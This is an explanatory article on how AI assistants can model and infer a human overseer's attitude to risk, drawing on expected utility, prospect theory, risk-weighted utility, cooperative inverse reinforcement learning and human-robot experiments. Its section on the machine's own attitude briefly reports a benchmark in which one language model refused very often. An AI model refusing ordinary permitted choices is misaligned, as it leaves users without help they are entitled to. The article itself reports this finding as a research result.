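# Modelling a human overseer's attitude to risk in the design of AI decision policies

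## What is a risk attitude, and what does it mean to treat one as a hidden parameter?

A risk attitude is how much expected gain a person will give up to avoid uncertainty or to take it on. People who give up expected gain for safety are risk-averse, those who give it up for the chance of a large win are risk-seeking, and those who rank options by their average result alone are risk-neutral. Risk attitudes matter in AI design because self-driving cars, trading programs and software assistants make choices with uncertain results for people who differ in how much risk they accept. Designers have to give such a system a policy, a rule that determines what it does given what it has observed. The policy should suit the overseer, the person whose interests the system serves and who can approve, reject or stop what it proposes.

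Suppose an assistant can take an action for its user that has a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 80. The action's expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the assistant should act if only expected value matters, though many sensible people would refuse the gamble.

Someone who refuses a gamble may agree with someone who takes it about the odds and the value of the prizes. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant at more than twice a mediocre one and both put their chance of getting a table there at 50%. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only the diners' rankings and the odds would make the same choice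 for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

Two quantities measure the difference. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble, and the risk premium is the expected value minus that amount. A user who is indifferent between the gamble above and a sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of 10 and a risk premium of 18. A risk-neutral user has a certainty equivalent of 28 and a risk premium of zero. A user who refuses the gamble outright has a negative certainty equivalent, which means they would pay to avoid it. We can't tell from either number why a user feels that way, and there are at least three quite different possible reasons.

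### A curved utility function

Expected utility theory keeps the averaging and changes what goes into it. Each outcome x gets a utility u(x), a number for how much the person values that outcome, and the person ranks options by

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

If each additional unit of money adds less utility than the one before, the curve of u flattens and the person is risk-averse about money. Economists often describe this curvature with a single parameter, the coefficient of relative risk aversion γ, in the formula u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where w is total wealth. At γ = 0 the person is risk-neutral, and at γ = 1 economists use u(w) = log w instead.

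Whether the user accepts the running gamble then depends heavily on their wealth. With γ = 1 and wealth of 1,000, the gamble's certainty equivalent is about 24, so the user accepts. With the same γ and wealth of only 100, a loss would leave the user with 20, and the certainty equivalent is about −20, so the user refuses. The value of γ above which the user refuses rises with wealth, from roughly 1.4 at a wealth of 200 to about 7 at 1,000 and about 71 at 10,000.

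That last figure is absurd, because someone with 10,000 and a γ of 71 would also have to refuse a coin flip between losing 100 and gaining any sum. Other formulas have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin showing that an expected-utility maximizer who rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. So curvature explains refusal well when 80 is a large part of what the user has, but poorly when the user is comfortable.

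### Loss aversion and distorted probabilities

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, started from the observation that people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, not as totals of wealth. Their model, cumulative prospect theory, describes how people choose and makes no claim about how they ought to. It has a value function in two parts:

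v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^α for losses.

The exponent α makes people less sensitive to differences between large amounts than between small ones. The coefficient λ is loss aversion, the factor by which a loss counts for more than an equal gain. The model also replaces each probability p with a decision weight. For a gamble with one gain and one loss, the weight is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1−p)^c)^(1/c),

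where c takes one value for gains and another for losses. With c below 1, as in the experiment described next, small probabilities count for more than they should and moderate or large ones for less.

Tversky and Kahneman fitted the model to choices by 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The median α was 0.88, the median λ was 2.25, and the median c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

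Setting α to 1 and leaving the probabilities undistorted isolates the effect of λ. The running gamble is then worth 60 − 32λ. At λ = 1 this is 28, the gamble's expected value. At λ = 2.25 it is −12, so the user refuses. The sign changes at λ = 1.875. The −12 is in units of gain, and this user counts each unit of loss 2.25 times, so the certainty equivalent is a sure loss of about 5.3. Distorting the probabilities with the 1992 medians would make refusal even more likely, because the 60% chance of winning would count as about 0.47 while the 40% chance of losing would stay near 0.39.

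### Weighting the worse outcomes

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two coffee drinkers both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first but will not risk a guaranteed cup without a very large upside. Expected utility theory can represent caution only through the curvature of the utility function u, so it has to describe both drinkers as valuing the second cup less than the first, which is false of the drinker who would enjoy both cups equally.

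The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility adds a second place. A risk function r turns the probability of doing better than the worst outcome into a weight. For two outcomes the rule is

REU = u(worse) + r(probability of the better) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r curves below that line, improvements that come only in the luckier cases get less weight than their probability. Suppose r(p) = p² and utility equals money. The 60% chance then gets a weight of 0.36, and the running gamble is worth −80 + 0.36 × 180 = −15.2. Anyone whose risk function gives a 60% chance a weight below 80/180, or about 0.44, refuses the gamble.

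The extra function also accommodates a common pair of preferences. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that no assignment of utilities yields both preferences.

A loss-averse user and a risk-weighting user both refuse the running gamble, so an assistant that saw only the refusal could not tell them apart. Their choices differ if every outcome goes up by 80, so that the choice is between a sure 80 and a 60% chance of 180. Neither option now involves a loss, so λ has no effect, and the loss-averse user values the gamble at 0.6 × 180 = 108 and takes it. The risk-weighting user values it at 0.36 × 180 = 64.8 and refuses again.

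Real people's choices changed considerably under this kind of shift. When Tversky and Kahneman made a possible loss worse, their subjects wanted about two units of extra gain for each unit of extra loss. When they raised all the amounts in the same problems until none was a loss, the rate fell to 0.97 in one problem and 1.35 in the other. This favours loss aversion as an explanation of those students' choices, though the other explanations may account for the rate staying above 1 in the second problem.

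### From values to behaviour

People are not consistent enough for any of these formulas to predict each choice. The certainty equivalents that Tversky and Kahneman's subjects gave for the same gamble in successive sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55. Designers therefore add random error, most often with the noisily rational model, in which people choose an option more often the higher its expected value. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, a study of robots working alongside people, write it as a softmax formula. In slightly different letters:

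P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(a′)),

where R(a) is the expected reward of action a, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β is a rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the person picks the best option almost every time.

For the running gamble, the formula compares 28 with 0. With β = 0.05, the user accepts about 80% of the time. Lowering β moves this rate towards 50% but never below it, so noise alone cannot make a risk-neutral user refuse most of the time. To fix this, Kwon and colleagues kept the softmax but replaced the expected reward with the prospect-theory value. With −12 in place of 28 and the same β, the predicted acceptance rate drops to about 35%.

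### The attitude as a hidden parameter

None of this helps an assistant that does not know its user's λ, γ or r. A hidden parameter is a fact about the person that the machine cannot observe, so it assigns probabilities to the possible values. The best-known formal version is in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human sees. Both start from the same prior distribution over θ. At each step, both observe the state of the world, act, and see what the other did.

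Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players have an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can discard the history of the interaction. In their example, θ is the human's preference for paperclips over staples, but it can also represent a risk attitude.

Suppose the assistant gives probability q to λ = 2.25 and 1 − q to λ = 1. Acting on the running gamble then has an average value of 28(1 − q) − 12q = 28 − 40q, so the assistant should act if q is below 0.7 and hold back if it is above. At q = 0.5 it acts, for an average of 8. If the user then turns the gamble down, and the assistant interprets the refusal through the softmax formula with β = 0.05, q rises to about 0.77 and the assistant should hold back. An assistant that can ask before acting can also defer, which means proposing the action, waiting for the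 overseer's decision, and carrying it out.

That calculation depends on a choice of units. Averaging over attitudes means adding up the valuations of two different possible people, and the sum above assumes that a gain is worth the same to both. An assistant that averaged certainty equivalents instead (28 and −5.3) would keep acting until q reached 0.84. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the issue by writing all rewards on one scale, which is reasonable for paperclips but less obviously reasonable here.

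Some attitudes to risk also fit the game better than others. Loss aversion and a curved utility function are ways of valuing outcomes, so a designer can write them into the reward and still have the robot maximize expected reward. Risk weighting depends on a gamble's whole spread of outcomes, so no reward on single outcomes can reproduce it. A designer who wants it has to make the robot maximize something other than expected reward.

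Later work has kept this approach. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot updates its belief about the human's goal after each human action. The paper stresses that the update depends on the human's entire policy, since a refusal is evidence of caution only given some account of how cautious and incautious people choose. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) gives the robot a joint belief over the parameters of the human's behaviour and over which of several models the human is following. A similar joint belief seems right for risk, because the assistant is unsure both of the size of λ and of whether λ explains the refusal.

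The original game assumes that the human knows θ, which looks too generous for this use. People evidently act on their risk attitudes without being able to state them in full, and *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study in which AI agents chose lotteries for people, traces misalignment to this inability. There may not be a single number to state. Tversky and Kahneman found almost no correlation between subjects' caution about likely gains and their caution about likely losses, and concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. A machine that estimates one λ from small bets and applies it to medical or career decisions makes an assumption that their data do not support.

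### Fixing the attitude by assumption

Most designers pick a risk attitude in advance instead of estimating it, often without saying so. The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the standard method of building an artificial agent makes this choice by default. Designers write down an objective that measures how well the agent meets its goals, then program or train the agent to maximize the expected value of that objective. The resulting agent is risk-neutral about goal achievement itself. It can still prefer £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300 if the objective gives less weight to each additional pound, but the method rules out any further caution, such as the second coffee drinker's. In robotics, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for learning what people want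 from their preferences still assume expected utility.

Other researchers allow for loss aversion but fix its size. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) gives the 1992 medians as typical values, including λ = 2.25, which was estimated from 25 students. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Their 2021 working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, gives a median of 1.69 for the same 607 estimates. At the mean, the running gamble is worth about −2.6 and the assistant should hold back, while at the median it is worth about 5.9 and the assistant should go ahead.

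People differ too much for an assistant to rely on a single average, even a more accurate one. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed representative samples of US adults with real money at stake and found that around half were loss tolerant, with λ below 1. In one sample of 1,000 people, 60% accepted an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12, a bet with a negative expected value, compared with only 28% of a student sample. The adults were not simply fond of gambling, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. An assistant with λ fixed at 2.25 would turn down the gamble in our running example for many people who would have taken it, and a risk-neutral assistant would take it for many who would not.

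### The machine's own attitude

A machine also has its own attitude to risk, separate from the one it attributes to its overseer. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured this in language models by offering them a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for the newer GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Newer models were generally closer to neutral, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and refused very often.

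Those figures describe how a model chooses when it faces a bet. They don't measure whether it can work out that a particular user would refuse the bet, or whether it would act on that knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the general distinction with a robot that watches people in the morning, which should learn that they want coffee but not come to want coffee itself. In the calculation with q above, the assistant is risk-neutral in one respect, because it averages over its uncertainty about λ without extra caution. It may still decline the gamble, because λ describes the user's attitude to risk.

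### A preference or a mistake?

Researchers disagree about whether a machine should give the user's λ this authority. Kwon and colleagues call risk-averse choice a cognitive bias. Their example is a person who takes $100 for certain over an 80% chance of $130, which has an expected value of $104. Buchak, in a paper drawn from her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, argues that expected utility theory leaves out part of what it is to pursue one's ends rationally, so someone who departs from it is not necessarily making an error. Thoma supports the same side with the example of a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 34% chance of saving three. Risk neutrality requires the gamble, because it saves 1.02 lives in expectation rather than 1, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving the one person.

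The critics also have serious arguments. People who give more weight to worse outcomes can end up abandoning their earlier plans or turning down free information. Loss aversion has the further problem that it can disappear when 80 is added to all the numbers. A curved utility function is the easiest of the three to defend, because hardly anyone thinks it is a mistake for a person with 100 to guard against losing 80.

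For a designer, the dispute is about where to put λ. If loss aversion is a preference, λ belongs in the objective, and the running gamble is worth −12 to a user with λ = 2.25. If loss aversion is an error, λ belongs only in the machine's model of how the user chooses. The machine then predicts the user's refusal just as accurately but still assigns the gamble a value of 28.

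## What goes wrong when a machine assumes that people are risk-neutral?

A machine that assumes its user is risk-neutral leaves λ out of both its objective and its model of how the user chooses. It therefore mispredicts the user's choices and makes plans based on those predictions. If it also learns what the user wants by watching the user choose, it infers the wrong preferences.

The running gamble shows how a wrong prediction can lead to a loss. As calculated earlier, the assistant predicts approval about 80% of the time, but a user with λ = 2.25 approves about 35% of the time. Suppose the assistant can start preparing before the user answers, which saves 10 if the user approves and wastes 15 if the user refuses. The assistant calculates an average benefit of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 from starting early, but the actual average is 0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 15, a loss of about 6.

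### Two experiments on prediction

Kwon and colleagues tested this kind of failure in 2020 with two tasks. In the first, they asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. Drivers who accelerated would get a $500 ticket if the light turned red, while those who stopped would return the car late and pay a fee. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions stated the probability, and others gave a record of earlier cars, such as 19 red lights in 380 attempts.

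Most people stopped in every version. By expected value, stopping was the better choice at 95%, but accelerating was better at 5%, where the expected cost of the ticket was only $25.

The researchers then fitted the noisily rational model and a risk-aware model, based on prospect theory, to these answers. They scored each model by the logarithm of its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted proportions are from the real ones, so a lower score means a better fit. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The two models did equally well in the 95% case, so the whole advantage came from the 5% case.

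In the second task, a person and a robot arm built a tower out of five cups. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stayed up, but it fell 80% of the time and then earned nothing. Fifty people answered online after watching videos of both towers, and a large majority chose the stable one. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 on their answers and the noisily rational model scored −1.3.

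Ten more people did the task in the laboratory. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with a robot using the noisily rational model and one with a robot using the risk-aware model. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot with the noisily rational model predicted the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to plan again. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, and both differences were statistically significant. People also rated that robot as more efficient and tended to prefer it as a partner, though with ten people the preference was only marginal.

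### How far the results go

The unstable tower has an expected value of 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, only one more than the stable tower, so even slight risk aversion can lead a person to choose the stable one. In Buchak's formula, a person prefers the stable tower if they give the 20% chance a weight below 20/105, or about 0.19.

People may choose the stable tower without being risk-averse. In the laboratory, they learned the odds from practice, and someone who built the unstable tower five times had about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it stand. Anyone who concluded that it stands less than 19% of the time would choose the stable tower on expected value alone. Risk aversion may not explain the traffic-light answers either, since people may stop at a yellow light because running a red one is dangerous and illegal, whatever the ticket costs.

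When Kwon and colleagues offered drivers choices between options with very different expected values, the drivers took the better option in 93% of trials. Assuming risk neutrality therefore seems to predict choices well when one option is clearly better, at least in this task. In the running gamble, the expected values differ by 28 and the possible loss is 80. The reason to predict that people will refuse it comes more from the studies of loss aversion than from these two tasks.

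The accuracy scores are also less impressive than they look. When most people choose the option with the lower expected value, the noisily rational model can do no better than a 50:50 forecast. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab reports that people preferred the stable tower 84% of the time in preliminary studies. With an 84% majority, a 50:50 forecast scores about −1.4, almost the same as the model's −1.3. The risk-aware model has six parameters, more than enough to match a single proportion, and both models were scored on the same answers they were fitted to. The significance tests on these scores seem to compare 30 random draws of the fitted parameters rather than people. The online cup test, for instance, has 29 degrees of freedom for 50 participants.

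The interference in the laboratory is better evidence, because the robot got in people's way whatever their reason for choosing the stable tower. But a robot that counted the towers people built in practice would probably have predicted the stable one too. A model of risk attitude is worth its extra parameters only if it also predicts people's choices in gambles that the machine has not seen.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on a small scale in their appendix. Seventeen people played two maze games in which one set of rewards applied with 95% probability and another with 5%. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict the moves in the other. The risk-aware model predicted better, and this time the comparison was between people. But players had only two minutes per game, so rough calculation may explain some of their moves.

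The maze choices also count against assuming that people are cautious instead of risk-neutral. Twelve of the 17 players gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen took a safe route worth about 0.9 points over one that gave 1.6 but had a 5% chance of losing 10, although the riskier route had the higher expected value. At least ten players must have made both choices. Prospect theory is consistent with this, because it holds that people overweight small probabilities of both gains and losses.

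### Evidence from other tasks

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave, to model ten people in a driving simulation. Each person followed an erratic lead car as closely as they could without hitting it. The study compared a risk-neutral model of these drivers with a more flexible one that could range from risk neutrality to planning for the worst case. The drivers ranged from roughly risk-neutral to highly risk-averse, and the risk-neutral model predicted their driving less accurately than the flexible one, especially where a collision was possible.

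Smith and Zhang (2025), in the later paper *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, studied partners whose attitude to risk the machine does not know in advance. They found that an agent that adapted to its partner's attitude coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner. The partners were simulated, so this is evidence that the method works when people behave as prospect theory describes.

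Smith and Zhang also ran trials with people, described in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They trained one robot to work with risk-averse partners and another to work with risk-seeking ones, then paired people with a robot that matched their attitude to risk or one that didn't, for seven games. They analysed data from 38 people. With a mismatched robot, teams earned less, completed fewer tasks and took longer. People also trusted that robot less, and their trust fell over time. Teams with a risk-averse person took more risks when the robot was mismatched.

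These trials limit what designers can conclude from the study by Kwon and colleagues. Modelling a person's risk attitude helps if the model is right, but a confident wrong guess does harm. Neither robot assumed risk neutrality, so we can't tell whether a neutral robot would have been a safer compromise. The researchers also created the risk attitudes by telling people either that a large penalty was likely or that a small one was unlikely. These messages changed what people believed about the odds, and a risk-neutral person who believed the first would also have played cautiously. The researchers excluded eight people who did not respond to the messages as intended.

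A single correction for everyone also looks unpromising in physical work. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which people handled a robot that might disturb their movements. One group adjusted its force to the likelihood of a disturbance, while the other always braced, however unlikely a disturbance was. If the robot told the second group that a disturbance was improbable, their behaviour would presumably change little.

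### Misreading what the person wants

In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the robots were given the value of each outcome in advance. Many machines have to learn these values from people's choices, and then assuming risk neutrality affects the values they learn as well as their predictions.

Suppose the running gamble is a choice of flights. The assistant can move its user to a route with a tight connection. There is a 60% chance that the user makes the connection, which is worth 100 to them, and a 40% chance that they miss it, which is as bad as losing 80. The user values sure amounts linearly but has the risk function r(p) = p², so they turn the gamble down, as before.

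A learner that assumes risk neutrality can explain the refusal only through the value of the outcomes. Suppose it already knows that success is worth 100. If a missed connection counts as a loss of L, a risk-neutral person refuses when

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × L ≤ 0,

which means that L is at least 150. The learner concludes that its user hates missed connections almost twice as much as they really do.

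On a later trip, the user is certain to miss a connection unless the assistant buys another ticket. Because of a mistake that began with a gamble, the assistant is willing to pay up to 150 for it. The user would pay no more than 80, because nothing is uncertain here and the risk function has no effect. If the ticket costs 120, the assistant buys it and leaves the user 40 worse off than if it had done nothing.

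More data of the same kind would make the estimate worse. This user accepts the gamble once p² × 180 exceeds 80, which means the chance of success, p, must exceed two-thirds. A risk-neutral person would start accepting at those odds only if a missed connection counted as a loss of 200. A learner that observed the user's choices at many odds would therefore settle on 200, even further from the true 80.

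The machine might detect the error if the prize also varied. With a prize of 20, the same reasoning gives a loss of about 169, and with a prize of 240 it gives 240. But a noisily rational learner can treat such inconsistencies as random error, lower its estimate of β, and keep assuming that people are risk-neutral.

A learner that assumes people are risk-neutral makes the opposite error about people who like risk. In Chapman and colleagues' survey, some people accepted an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12. The learner would conclude from these choices that losing $12 matters to them no more than gaining $10. It would then not give up a certain gain of $11 on their behalf to save them from a certain loss of $12.

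How wrong the learner is depends on why the user refused. If the user turned down the flight because of loss aversion with λ = 2.25, a loss of 80 matters as much to them as a gain of 180, so the assistant would be right to pass up a gain of 150 to prevent that loss. It would still be wrong to pay 120 for the ticket, because the price is also a loss and the user minds it just as much per unit.

Tung and colleagues looked for this kind of error in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot had seven possible moves, such as slowing down or turning left, and each had several possible outcomes, some involving collisions. Simulated users compared pairs of moves. Some users followed expected utility, some prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters, and some a stronger version with λ = 3. One learner assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the user's risk parameters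 along with the reward.

For users who followed prospect theory, the second learner chose better moves in new scenes as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner stayed clearly worse. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner had distorted the reward to account for the users' caution. This is plausible, but they measured the quality of the chosen moves, and the learner could also have chosen worse moves because it failed to allow for the users' attitude to risk when choosing. A test on scenes whose outcomes are certain would show which explanation is right. For users who followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better, because the second learner's extra parameters only slowed learning.

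In tasks with many steps, a risk-neutral learner may have no correct reward to find. Most learners look for a reward that assigns a number to each step, and then add up the numbers. Suppose a user has logarithmic utility and a wealth of 200. A first loss of 80 lowers the user's utility by 0.51. A second lowers it by 1.10, because it takes the user's wealth from 120 to 40, so no single number for "lose 80" is correct for both losses.

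Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no step-by-step reward ranks all policies in the same order as any of the standard risk-averse utility functions. A designer can avoid the problem by including the user's current wealth in what the machine observes at each step, but has to realise beforehand that wealth matters. Skalse and Abate also show that for almost any single policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, there is a reward that makes it come out best. A learner could therefore match everything the user did and still rank the alternatives wrongly.

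This harm is hard to measure because researchers have no independent record of what real people want. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) therefore used simulated people with various biases, including loss aversion. A machine observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and assigned probabilities to 64 possible sets of rewards. When it treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, its estimate of the rewards could end up worse than before it had observed anything. Similarly, in the flight example, an assistant that had guessed 100 for a missed connection would have been closer to the truth than one that learned 200.

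Chan and colleagues also found that a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The type does matter, though. An assistant that attributed the user's refusal of the flight to loss aversion would stop overpaying for tickets, since it would count the price as a loss too, but it would still give up a guaranteed gain of 120 to spare the user a missed connection worth 80.

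## How can a machine infer a person's risk attitude from choices?

A machine can infer a risk attitude by starting with several candidates and giving more weight to those that predict the person's choices better. The earlier assistant did this when it gave equal odds to λ = 1 and λ = 2.25 and then saw the user refuse the running gamble. Under the softmax formula with β = 0.05, a user who values a gamble at V accepts it with probability

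1 / (1 + exp(−V/20)).

A user with λ = 1 refuses the running gamble about 20% of the time and a user with λ = 2.25 about 65%, so a refusal is about 3.3 times as likely to come from the more loss-averse user. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, which is why one refusal raised the probability of λ = 2.25 to about 77%. A second refusal raises it to about 91%, and an acceptance after that lowers it to about 82%.

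These figures depend on assumptions about the user. If the user answers more erratically, with β = 0.01, the first refusal raises the probability only to 55%. A second refusal is new evidence only if the user thinks about the gamble again instead of repeating a remembered answer. The assistant can also reach the wrong answer if its candidates don't include the user's true λ. A user with λ = 1.5 accepts about 65% of the time, and an assistant that considers only 1 and 2.25 will eventually become almost certain that λ is 1, because 1 fits the user's choices slightly better than 2.25.

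Designers can also estimate a person's risk attitude on a continuous range instead of choosing from a short list. In *CONV-FINRE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI financial advisers, ten people chose among ten stocks at 23 points in a simulated market. For each person, the researchers estimated one weight for volatility and one for large falls in price, using a softmax formula with a penalty on large weights. The penalty pulls both estimates towards zero, which is risk neutrality, so the method will tend to understate strong attitudes when it has data on only a few choices. The participants rated written summaries of their estimated attitudes at 7.8 out of 9 for accuracy. Such a rating is better evidence if people also reject summaries of someone else's attitudes.

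### Caution as a set of probabilities

Majumdar, Singh and others introduced risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning in 2017 to learn an attitude without first choosing a formula for it. Singh and colleagues extended the method later that year. They describe a person by a coherent risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number and meets four conditions:

- An option that never costs more than another does not get a higher number.
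- A sure extra cost raises the number by exactly that cost.
- Doubling every cost doubles the number.
- The number for two risks together is no higher than the sum of their separate numbers, because one risk may offset the other.

Under any rule that meets these conditions, the person acts as if they had a set of probability distributions in mind and judged each option by the one that makes it look worst. For the running gamble, each distribution is a probability of losing. A risk-neutral person's set contains only the true probability, 40%. If the set runs from 40% to 60%, the person judges the gamble at 60%, where it is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 = −8, and refuses it. If the set contains every probability, the person treats the loss as certain and values the gamble at −80.

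The four conditions rule out some familiar kinds of caution. One requires that adding 80 to every outcome raise the gamble's certainty equivalent by exactly 80, but for a loss-averse user with λ = 2.25 it rises from about −5 to 108. Logarithmic utility fails the doubling condition, because someone with that utility may refuse a large gamble but accept a scaled-down version of it. Buchak's risk weighting with r(p) = p² meets all four conditions if utility is linear. A designer who wants to allow for loss aversion or curved utility has to build it into the costs.

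The learner begins with the set of all possible distributions, which amounts to assuming that the person is extremely cautious. After each observed action, it considers the distributions under which no small change to the action would have lowered the expected cost, and finds the highest expected cost that any of them gives the action. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The person's set cannot contain a distribution that gives the action a higher expected cost than this maximum, so the learner removes all such distributions.

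If a user accepts the running gamble, the learner removes every loss probability above 100/180, or about 56%, because a user with any of those in their set would have refused. A refusal removes nothing, because it implies that the user's set extends to at least 56%, and the learner's set already extends that far. The estimate can therefore only become less cautious as the learner observes more choices.

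Choices of degree, such as how hard to brake, are more informative than yes-or-no answers. Singh and colleagues proved that the learner's predictions eventually match the person's actions if costs curve smoothly with the action. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, the learner's set came close to the true one after about 20 observations.

Their driving game needed a different version of the method. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car braked, accelerated or carried on, each with 30% probability, or changed lanes with 10% probability. A driver's plan includes reactions to manoeuvres that the lead car never makes, and these unobserved reactions make the optimization too hard to solve. So the researchers adjusted the boundaries of the set until the observed driving was as likely as possible under a softmax formula. They fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it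 on another minute.

Modelling risk attitude reduced the error in predicting following distance, compared with a risk-neutral model, by 22% for the most cautious driver but by less than 4% for three of the ten drivers. The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths back and drove as if the chance of braking were between 50% and 85%, but nobody had told the drivers that the true chance was 30%. This driver may have been averse to risk or may have misjudged the odds. The difference matters to a designer, who could correct a misjudgement by telling the driver the odds.

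### Fitting a value function

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) chose the formula for a person's risk attitude in advance and estimated its parameters from behaviour. They model a person who learns by comparing each outcome with what they expected. A prospect-theory value function weights the difference, so a disappointment can change the person's behaviour more than an equally large pleasant surprise. The algorithm starts with estimates of the function's parameters, predicts how a person with those parameters would behave, and adjusts the estimates to bring the prediction closer to the observed behaviour. They demonstrated it on a simple grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers facing changing prices, which used a company's data on prices and travel times.

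Because the value function has a reference point, it can describe someone who is cautious about gains but takes risks to avoid losses. A coherent risk measure cannot describe an attitude that changes when all the outcomes shift by the same amount. Singh and colleagues object that the right formula is hard to know beforehand, and that recomputing the predicted behaviour after every adjustment is slow in large problems. Their own model is flexible enough that it slightly overfitted the most cautious driver's data and sometimes predicted braking too early.

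### Choosing what to ask

A machine can ask a person to make informative choices instead of waiting for them to come up. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023), the learner starts with a list of candidate risk attitudes, and the person chooses between two gambles in each round. For each candidate, the learner calculates the regret, which is how much worse the chosen gamble is than the better one by that candidate's standards. A candidate's probability shrinks exponentially as its total regret grows. One version of the method chooses the next question using the two leading candidates. It calculates each one's regret if the person picks the gamble that ranks higher under the other, and looks for the pair of gambles that gives the largest product of the two regrets.

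The same rule works for λ. In the running gamble, a user with λ = 1 would have a regret of 28 from refusing, and a user with λ = 2.25 would have a regret of 12 from accepting, so the product is 336. Raising the possible loss from 80 to 108 changes the regrets to 16.8 and 37.2, and the product to about 625. If the two values of λ start out equally likely, a user's accepting the new gamble would lower the probability of λ = 2.25 to about 16%, compared with 31% for the original gamble. A refusal would be slightly less informative than before, raising the probability to 74% instead of 77%.

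Cheng and colleagues proved that for any two different attitudes of the type they study, there is a question that separates them, as long as there are at least three different outcomes. If every option leads to either 0 or 100, everyone picks the option with the best chance of 100, whatever their attitude to risk. The gamble in the running example can reveal something about a person's attitude because the choice involves three outcomes (100, 0 and −80).

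In simulations with 36 candidate risk attitudes, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one, and designed questions were much faster. Unlike real people, the simulated people never made mistakes. When the researchers left the true attitude off the list, the designed questions led to the nearest candidate, much as the assistant above settled on λ = 1 for a user with 1.5. They also showed that a single question can be enough if the learner already knows how the person values each outcome and offers one option per candidate. With 36 candidates, the person would have to compare 36 gambles at once, which few people could do reliably.

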